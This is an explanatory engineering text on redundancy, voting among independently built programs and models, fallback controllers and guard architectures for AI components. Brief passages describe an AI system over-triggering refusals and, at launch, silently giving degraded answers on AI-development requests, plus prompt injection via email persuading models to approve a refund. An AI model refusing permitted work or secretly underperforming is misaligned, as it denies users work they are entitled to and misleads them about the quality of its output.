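In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to write the same missile-defence program. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes, evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

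The shared mistakes came from similar reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with the original specification, using five agent systems and 23 language models to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the table, the figure of 126 and the last row follow from the published results.

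| Result over a million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

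In both experiments, the programs did not fail independently. Multiplying the failure rates of the agents' programs gives less than one expected failure in a million tests, but there were 131, over 400 times as many. Yet voting still cut average failures by two thirds for the agents' programs and by a factor of about 17 for the students'. Of the 17,296 possible trios of agent-written programs, 68 percent never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

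The average overstates how much voting helped for most of the agents' programs. One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Without that program, single programs failed 173 times on average, not far above the 131 with voting. The trios that did fail averaged 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, so voting removed the scattered errors but left one group of shared errors almost intact.

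Most of the shared errors came from conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs came from different agent systems. The very unreliable program inflates the number of joint failures expected if programs failed independently, so comparing the 429 observed with the 115 expected understates the problem. Among the 13 Pascal programs, about 3 joint failures would be expected, but there were 419.

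The students' experiment was controversial. Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several former students blamed its results on a casual development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own published experiments, and that a NASA project using a method close to the critics' had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

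Bishop raises a different doubt, that the launch problem may be something of a worst case. Many of the launch conditions are true if any one of several alternatives is true, so an error in one alternative stays hidden until all the others are false. Errors in different programs then tend to surface on the same inputs. Results from other problems vary widely. Bishop reports that voting made failures 13 times rarer in a flight-control experiment but only 4 times rarer in the NASA project. Knight and Leveson's figures imply a factor of 30 for the NASA project.

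### Shared errors in language models

Two language models can also choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance.

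Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Shared errors also affect the common practice of having one model grade another. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

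*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested how shared mistakes affect a majority vote by giving 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gives no way to identify which one. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

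Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, and the vote of 15 models did not improve on the best one. It did beat 11 of them, so voting is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Someone who has a set of questions with known answers would do better to use it to find the best model, and then rely on that model. The 15 models were right 74.6 percent of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models with that average would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

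### Which kinds of diversity helped?

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) compared three ways of making programs differ. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Nogueira and colleagues removed programs that failed three basic tests, then counted a program as correct if it passed all the remaining tests for its problem. On average, 88 percent of single programs were correct, compared with 90 percent of three-program votes and 91 percent of five-program votes.

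They then divided the improvement from voting by the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. A result of 1 means the two improvements were equal. The table shows the results for votes among three programs.

| What varied | Same for all three programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

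Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. The best pairing achieved 59 percent of the possible gain. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which got 98 percent of its programs right after the basic tests. Most of the models were small or older, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

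Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same underlying mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout.

Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. This finding and that of Kim and colleagues can both be true because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured how often two programs failed the same test. Two strong models might rarely fail together but still give the same wrong answer when they do.

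Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared adding models with adding cameras for object detection in a driving simulator. They ran one model on images from up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart, and up to five models on images from the centre camera. Coverage is the share of detections that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. In principle, these are the upper and lower limits on how well any voting rule can do.

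A single detector scored 0.81 on both coverage and certainty. Using five cameras raised coverage to 0.90 and lowered certainty to 0.69, while using five models raised coverage to 0.96 and lowered certainty to 0.63. Two YOLO models, which have similar architectures, reached a coverage of only about 0.85. Two dissimilar models, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.93, although SSD was the weakest of the five models in the main comparison. All the cameras were of the same type, so the experiment doesn't show how much a laser scanner would add.

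High coverage helps only if the voting rule selects the right detections. Nagao and Machida scored the results by mean average precision, the measure Hawkins used for the road-sign detector. Four models together scored 0.61 when the system kept every object that at least half of them reported, compared with 0.59 for the best single model. Adding cameras lowered the score under every rule they tried, partly because the test counted only objects visible to the centre camera, which put the other cameras at a disadvantage.

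AI components from different suppliers can still make many of the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal values. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs still accepted 8.9 percent of the false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from one family. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. A model from another family may make more errors, even if fewer of them are shared. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so engineers should measure the joint errors of the pair they plan to use.

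A shared specification undermines all these kinds of diversity. In one reactor-shutdown experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual mistakes but few of those caused by the shared specification. Similarly, three detectors trained on the same labelled images can all learn from the same labelling errors, such as objects with no box drawn around them.

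### Measuring shared errors

The simplest measure is the rate of joint failures divided by the product of the separate failure rates. This ratio is 1 if the components fail independently, higher if they tend to fail on the same inputs, and lower if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose two detectors each miss 50 of 5,000 people. If they failed independently, they would both miss the same person 0.5 times on average, so if they both miss the same 10 people, the ratio is 20. The estimate is rough with so few joint misses, and a ratio measured by day may not hold at night.

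Such a test needs images or questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some shared errors without knowing the answers. They ask each model about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check can't find a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In a comparison of the models' text answers, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove at least 11 percent false.

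### Choosing a voting rule

The best rule depends on which error is more dangerous. Suppose three independent detectors each miss 1 percent of people and report a person on 1 percent of empty floors.

| The arm stops if a person is reported by | People missed | False stops on an empty floor |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detector | 1 in a million | 3% |
| At least two detectors | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three detectors | 3% | 1 in a million |

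If an arm can injure someone, stopping it whenever any one detector reports a person may be worth the lost production. Shared errors would change the first row most. If all three detectors fail in the same 1 situation in 1,000, stopping on any single report still misses at least 1 person in 1,000.

Voting rules can also take account of how certain each model is. Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the models give each answer and picks the one with the highest total. Weighted voting gives better models more influence. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compared these rules on three image models. In that test, a severe error is one that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 20 as 70.

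| Method | Correct (%) | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 98.13 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88 | 17 |
| Soft vote | 98.32 | 14 |
| Soft vote, weighted by each model's safety record | 98.40 | 11 |

The test set had about 6,300 images, so the best vote got only about 17 more images right than the best model. Weighting by safety led to only three fewer severe errors than plain soft voting, which is weak evidence that it works better, though the idea seems sensible. Soft voting also depends on calibration, since an overconfident model can outweigh two correct models with lower confidence.

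### Outvoting an error or raising an alarm

A majority vote masks an error, because the system acts on the majority's answer and carries on. Engineers can instead use just two components, treat any disagreement as an alarm, and switch to a fallback. If the two are independent and each is wrong with probability p, both are wrong with probability p², about a third of the failure rate of a three-way vote. However, the system is interrupted more often. With p = 1/100, the two components disagree in about 2 percent of cases.

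Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that compared the outputs of two programs and switched to a safe response when the outputs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. Swedish railways set signals to red when two programs gave different results. An aircraft's main flight controls can't switch off safely, so they need enough redundancy to keep working.

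In the Colombian-law test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only 5. If a firm had treated any disagreement as an alarm and used an answer only when every model agreed, at least 95 percent of the answers it used would have been right, compared with 84.3 percent for the majority vote. But the firm would have had to send about two thirds of the questions to a lawyer.

An alarm triggered by disagreement does not catch errors that the components share. In the earlier example, where 1 situation in 1,000 defeats every detector, two detectors both miss about 1 person in 900, which is hardly better than the three-way vote's 1 in 800. Components can also disagree when nothing is wrong. If two trains approach a junction, two programs may choose to stop different trains, and both choices may be safe, but the railway has to follow one program consistently. Two language models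 can word the same correct answer differently, so engineers have to convert the answers to a common form before comparing them.

Comparing the programs' outputs also helps find faults during development. In a rerun of the reactor protection project, engineers investigated every disagreement between the programs and found 31 of the 33 known faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, found a smaller share of the faults. Bishop suggests that this difference in procedure may partly explain the result, because when two programs make the same mistake, they can outvote the correct one and the fault is missed.

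### Why attacks transfer

All the calculations above use average rates over ordinary inputs, but attackers choose their inputs. Gao and colleagues changed the traffic-sign images slightly, in a series of small steps calculated to cause errors. The majority vote's accuracy fell from 97.89 to 61.74 percent. The three models alone scored between 47 and 57 percent, so voting still helped, but the system was no longer usable. The majority vote made 338 severe errors, and the weighted soft vote made 48. Part of the difference may be because the majority vote used the weakest model's answer when all three disagreed. Treating such a disagreement as an alarm would have been safer.

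Attacks can transfer from one model to another because models trained on similar images with the same labels tend to rely on similar visual cues. Ghanem links transfer in particular to shared ancestry, such as the same starting weights, training on the outputs of the same older model, or architectures from the same family. Models from different companies may also have learnt from the same public data, which an attacker may have tampered with. If several language models read the same email, instructions hidden in it reach all of them.

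Ghanem expects that conventional program analysers and formal proofs, for the kinds of fault they cover, will avoid the blind spots that trained models share. For example, an email might persuade three language models to approve a refund, but it would not change the payment record that a permission rule looks up.

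## What should the system do once a problem is detected?

A monitor that flags a strange image reduces risk only if the system then does something safer than the AI component would have done, and does it soon enough. In the factory example, occasional late stops more than tripled the rate of dangerous misses. Engineers therefore have to choose the fallback together with the monitor, and work out how late the fallback can start and still prevent harm.

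### A simple backup for a complex component

For machines, the usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces to papers from 1998 and 2001. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module switches control to the baseline controller when the advanced one is about to take the machine into a state from which the baseline could not recover.

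Aviation has a standard for this pattern, which it calls run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), numbered F3269-21, was written with drones in mind. In the standard, the complex function is the part that designers cannot assure by normal aviation methods, such as a trained model. A safety monitor tracks this function, the aircraft's behaviour or both. When something goes wrong, the monitor triggers a switch that selects the output of a recovery function instead, which might level the aircraft or land it. An input manager checks the data these parts use. A person may act as the complex function or as a recovery function.

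Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on this edition, explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job would normally need. If an error in that job could destroy the aircraft, all three parts need the strictest level. Designers must also have a suitable monitor and a working recovery function for every condition in which the complex function operates. For example, a parachute that needs 30 metres to open will not work below that height, so the designers must either add another recovery function for take-off and landing or prevent the model from controlling the aircraft below 30 metres.

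Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Cofer (2020) asks in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* whether the parts around a model can be easier to verify than the model itself. His example, a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre line, partly avoids the problem because conventional monitors can estimate the aircraft's position from GPS, inertial sensors or simple image processing, and the fallback is to brake.

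### The last moment to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the baseline controller, the backup, can keep the system safe from then on. These states are the system's safe set when the backup is in control. The decision module must switch to the backup while the system is still in one of them. A weaker backup has fewer recoverable states, so it has to take over earlier.

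In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) calculate when a backup controller must take over from a neural network that steers a simulated rover between obstacles at up to 0.8 metres per second. The backup brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so the rover needs 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. It must also stay 0.2 metres clear of obstacles, plus 1 centimetre to allow for objects that stick out between two sensors. At top speed, the backup must therefore take over before an obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres. Every tenth of a second, the decision module simulates the network's next command and switches to the backup if that command would put the rover in a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

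Looking one step ahead is enough if the simulation matches the machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They injected faults into its main controller. In a simulation that used the same equations as the decision module, looking one step of 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The same method failed badly on the real robot, which those equations did not match exactly. The table adds up their results for two backup controllers, used separately and together, on circular paths of three sizes.

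| Look-ahead (s) | Times the backup took over | Times the robot broke the limit | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay, so the backup had less room than the decision module calculated. All three failures with the half-second look-ahead happened when the robot could also switch between its two backups. Jäger and colleagues found the longer look-ahead by trial, and 70 takeovers without a failure are too few to show that failures are rare. They suggest adding the missing effects to the equations so that the margin can be calculated instead.

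Some systems cannot correct a mistake once they have acted on it. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the pump cannot take a dose back. The most it can do is switch off, so the decision module has to reject a harmful dose while the patient's blood sugar is still normal. Software agents that send money or publish files need the same early check because they cannot undo those actions either.

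### Adding up the time

A fallback works if detecting the problem, deciding, switching and acting together take less time than the harm needs to occur:

t_detect + t_decide + t_switch + t_act < t_harm.

Suppose the factory's detector watches a zone that begins 1.2 metres outside the arm's reach. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses that distance in 0.75 seconds.

| Step | Time (s) |
|---|---|
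| Detect: the camera takes an image and the detector reports a person | 0.15 |
| Decide: the monitor waits for a second image to confirm it | 0.10 |
| Switch: the controller drops the current command and orders a stop | 0.05 |
| Act: the brakes bring the arm to rest | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.65 |

This leaves a margin of 0.1 seconds. If the monitor waited for two more images to avoid false alarms, the total would rise to 0.85 seconds and the arm would stop too late. Someone running at 3 metres per second would reach the arm in 0.4 seconds, so the zone would have to begin about 2 metres from the arm to protect runners.

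The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard described a similar calculation for aircraft. It added the delays of the sensors, the monitor and the recovery function to the aircraft's response time, and had designers set the monitor's threshold to trigger recovery early enough to cover the total, with an extra buffer if necessary.

Each entry should be close to the longest time the step can take, because an average can be much shorter than the slowest cases. Jäger and colleagues' decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average, but the slowest of its 81,749 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times as long. Even that delay was harmless because the robot gave a new command only every 50 milliseconds. The robot left its path because of how it moved, so a faster computer would not have helped.

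### When may the AI component take over again?

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until someone re-enabled the advanced controller. This is safe, but one bad command can end a mission. An automatic return needs a stricter condition than the first switch, or control may jump back and forth at the boundary. Phan and colleagues' rover switches to the backup when an obstacle is 0.41 metres away and switches back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes another method, a minimum dwell time under the backup that is long enough for the machine to settle.

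These rules check whether the machine is out of danger, but the AI component may still have the fault that caused the switch. In Cofer's design, a separate monitor therefore checks whether the camera images resemble the training data before the aircraft recovers from a temporary slowdown or halt. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treated repeated takeovers during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. A sensible rule for the factory would be to let the arm restart by itself once or twice a shift, and then require an engineer to look at it.

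Phan and colleagues also retrained the network while the backup was in control. In tests of 1,000 runs without the backup, the rover reached the switching condition in 100 runs before retraining and 8 after. But these tests were in simulation, with the same obstacles as in training. On a real machine, retraining can change behaviour that engineers have already tested, so automatically returning control to a retrained network needs stronger evidence than returning it to the old one.

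### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | When it suits | Hazards it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still is safe, and the system can stop in time | A collision from behind; a blocked exit; a task left half done |
| Reduced operation | Lower speed or fewer permissions remove most of the danger | The AI component keeps making errors, with smaller effects |
| Simpler controller | The machine has to keep moving | A sudden change of course; faults in the backup |
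| Refusal | Leaving a request unanswered does little harm | The user goes without urgent help or turns to a worse source |
| Transfer to a person | There is enough time, and the person can see what is wrong | A late or mistaken response |

Reduced operation is useful when the monitor's output is uncertain. Cofer's taxiing aircraft has three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. If the uncertainty clears, the aircraft has avoided a needless stop on the runway, where another aircraft might be about to land.

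Stopping a software agent is easy, but it can leave the system in an unsafe state. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases, and the guard stops it after it has deleted a record from the first but before it has written that record to the second. The record is now lost. The fallback should undo the unfinished step, which is possible only if the designers have kept a copy or made the two operations indivisible.

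### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The woman entered the taxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, and immediate braking would have prevented the taxi from hitting her. The taxi sent its first braking command about half a second later, after covering about 14 of the 21.5 feet, and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

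| Seconds after the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along the road |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode, and it slows down |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a tyre on her legs |

The taxi dragged her for 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

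Pulling over was a deliberate fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on the kind of collision, including its location and apparent severity. It mistook this frontal impact for a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the engineering consultancy Exponent attributed the decision to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. In this case too, harm occurred although Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense.

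The choice of fallback thus depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of the woman. The taxi could have stayed still without knowing where she was. The industry calls the taxi's intended end state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have led Cruise to favour pulling over, though the investigation does not confirm this.

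The taxi had stopped at 1.78 seconds, and if it had stayed there, it would not have dragged the woman. Waiting might have blocked a lane for some minutes, but moving risked crushing someone. After a collision, a vehicle should therefore move only when it has positive evidence that the space around and under it is clear. A car stopped on a railway crossing is an exception, and designers have to identify such places in advance.

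The reaction to wheel slip worked better. This fallback did not depend on detecting a person, so the taxi stopped even though it did not recognise that one was causing the slip. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the taxi would have stayed still in this case. It estimated that this fault could again cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would rarely reveal it.

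### How well do people take over?

Remote staff several hundred miles away connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, too soon for any person to intervene. Waiting would have given the staff time to look, and Koopman recommends it despite the pressure to clear the road.

Cruise also responded poorly, even though the remote staff connected to the taxi quickly. The staff saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet Cruise first classed the crash as minor and took about two hours to upgrade it. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they had to ask the remote staff to keep the taxi still.

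Engineers who rely on a person to respond should measure response times with their own operators, during ordinary work and without warning, because one crash cannot show how fast people usually respond. They should then use a slow response time in the time budget. If a supervisor needed 2 seconds to notice the alarm and press a button, the factory's total would rise from 0.65 to 2.65 seconds, and the zone would have to begin more than 4 metres from the arm. It is usually better for the machine to reach a safe state by itself before a person decides what happens next.

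A person who is present and ready can do more. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that has relied on a human safety pilot as a backup for two decades. They also describe a design for a learning autopilot in which an automatic recovery function is the first backup and the pilot is the second. Putting the automatic function first makes sense because a pilot may be unable to take control, as was the case for the F-16 pilot who fainted in 2016.

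### Falling back to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, has a different kind of backup, an older and less capable model called Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers check every request, and if they flag one on certain topics, including cybersecurity and biology, Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the system can also be set to refuse. According to a company statement that Constellation Research quotes, Anthropic's own apps show the user a notice, label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and keep the conversation on the weaker model until the user switches back.

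A weaker model would be a poor fallback for most errors because it makes more of them. It suits this hazard because the danger comes from what the stronger model can do, such as help someone build a cyberattack. The system also has time to switch models, since it can check a request before anyone sees an answer. Switching doesn't help when the classifiers miss a harmful request.

False alarms also inconvenience users less with the weaker model, because a harmless question still gets an answer. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and said that they would catch some harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. If a weaker answer inconveniences users a fifth as much as a refusal, the company can accept five times as many false alarms for the same total inconvenience.

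An average can hide differences between users. On its help page, Anthropic told people in cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates and advised against using the model for professional biology research, though it planned to give approved biologists access to the unrestricted version. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker model.

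Silicon Canals reported that, at launch, the system silently gave worse answers to requests about developing advanced language models instead of using a visible fallback. This created its own hazard, because a programmer could have built on such an answer without knowing it was worse. By June 11, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Anthropic had called this the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, which also gave developers a reason that their software could read.

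### When the fallback does more harm than good

Switching to a fallback needlessly can cause harm as well as lost work if the fallback is itself dangerous. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 10 justified emergency stops and 1,000 needless ones a year. If half of the justified stops prevent a collision and 1 in 500 needless stops causes a rear-end collision, emergency stopping prevents five collisions and causes two. With 3,000 needless stops, it would cause six and do more harm than good, assuming that the collisions are equally severe. Braking more gently when the evidence is weak could help more than improving the detector.

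False alarms also undermine users' confidence in the system, according to the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard. Some come from parts of the system other than the AI component. For example, Jäger and colleagues' backup once took over for a single step because the navigation software had redrawn the path with a sudden bend.

The handover can also be dangerous if the two controllers give very different commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes mixing their outputs with changing weights to avoid an abrupt switch. Jäger and colleagues object that a mixture is hard to verify because the two commands can cancel each other. If the AI component steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, an equal mixture would send the vehicle straight into it. When the backup response is to stop, engineers can smooth the handover more safely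 by limiting how sharply the brakes engage and allowing for the extra time this takes.

A fallback that rarely runs can also contain unnoticed faults, so engineers should trigger it on purpose, on the real machine and under the worst conditions it has to handle, with people kept clear. Jäger and colleagues also injected faults in a more realistic simulation that included wheel slip. A half-second look-ahead kept the simulated robot within its limit in every run, but it failed three times on the physical robot.

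## How should the measures be arranged within the whole system?

A guard that works on a test bench can still fail in the finished system if it gets its information from the AI component it is supposed to check, because an error in the component then affects the guard too. Engineers therefore have to decide which parts of the system the safety argument will rely on, and protect those parts from anything that could make the other parts fail.

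### Guard the component or assure it?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives. In the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts they can verify by conventional methods. In the trustworthiness perspective, they build confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and analysis, and count that confidence as part of the safety argument.

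The main advantage of the first approach is that engineers can make a strong claim about the whole system while assuming little about the model. They already treat bought-in software this way when they can't find out how the supplier developed it. The drawback is that a simple guard usually has little information about its surroundings, so it tends to act late and abruptly.

The best argument for the second approach is that a better model can recognise danger earlier and respond more gently, for example by changing lanes instead of braking hard. Bloomfield and Rushby object that supporters of this approach often misjudge how much confidence a hazard requires. Some speak of existential risk, which would require stricter assurance than aircraft software does, but then rely on testing and on teams that try to provoke failures.

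Most real systems fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the model behaving well. Bloomfield and Rushby propose nesting the guards. The first guard may use AI, a simpler one checks it, and the last uses no AI. The factory can improve its people detector so that the arm rarely has to stop suddenly, and still base its safety claim on the laser scanner alone.

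### Guards with and without AI

A guard needs a local model of the current situation, such as where the nearest person is, and a domain model of how things behave, such as how far a car travels while braking. Engineers can often write the domain model by hand and verify it, but the local model is harder to build and verify because it depends on perception.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if its guard uses no AI for perception or action and engineers can verify it conventionally. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, called a geofence. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays outside. The AI component can fly any route inside the fence. The guarantee covers only leaving the airspace, so preventing collisions inside the fence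 would need another guard.

The reliability of a self-driving car's guard usually isn't assured, because the guard depends on a trained model to find other road users. If that model misses a pedestrian, the guard will treat the road as clear, even if its formula for braking distance has been verified.

Sometimes changing the task removes the problem. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. On public roads, designers can add a simple emergency brake that reacts to any obstacle ahead, but the brake covers only some of the hazards. One US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at junctions.

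The AI component also has to account for how the guard will react. An AI planner may correctly classify a narrow path past a parked van as safe, while the emergency brake acting as its guard would treat the van as an obstacle and stop the car. The planner must then choose a wider path, or the guard will keep interrupting safe driving.

### Eight arrangements

Bloomfield and Rushby compare an action guard, which checks what the AI component plans to do, with a backup guard, which uses conventional sensing and can override everything else.

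| Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI perception and action, no guard | No | Everything depends on the model |
| 2. The same, with a conventional backup guard | Yes | Crude or frequent interventions |
| 3. The same as 1, with an action guard that uses the AI's local model | No | A perception error misleads both |
| 4. Action guard and backup guard together | Yes, through the backup | Perception errors still get past the action guard |
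| 5. An action guard with its own AI perception | No | Nobody has verified either local model |
| 6. Two different perception systems that build one local model | Weakly | Shared errors, and errors in combining the two |
| 7. Arrangement 6 with a backup guard | Yes, through the backup | The backup may still act too often or too harshly |
| 8. Arrangement 7 with several backups for different conditions | Yes, if the part that selects the backup is sound | Selecting the wrong backup |

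The factory's detector and scanner form arrangement 2. If engineers add a rule that slows the arm when the detector reports someone approaching, the system becomes arrangement 4. The arm then slows down before the scanner has to cut the power. If the detector misses someone, the rule does nothing, but the scanner can still stop the arm.

The extra guard can also make a car's reactions less abrupt. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup would detect an unidentified obstacle at the last moment and brake hard. An action guard with its own, more cautious perception could have changed lanes earlier.

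Separate perception systems can disagree, and if each guard keeps its own local model, differences between the models can cause false alarms. Combining them into one model avoids this, but the method of combining can itself fail. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a method in which the system predicts each sensor's next reading from its local model, then corrects the model to reduce the prediction error. A large error serves as a warning. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the camera images, the system can slow down in case something it hasn't detected, such as a white truck against pale clouds, is hiding the vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this method to justify only modest confidence, so they keep the conventional backup.

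Arrangement 8 gives each small region of the operational design domain its own backup, much as Koopman and colleagues proposed separate limits for each region. In heavy traffic, the backup could be forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could be cameras that look further ahead, with conventional image processing and speed control. Bloomfield and Rushby think conventional software might be able to identify the current region, but the National Academies warn that a detector of operating conditions that relies on machine learning will make its own errors.

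### Control, limitation and shutdown

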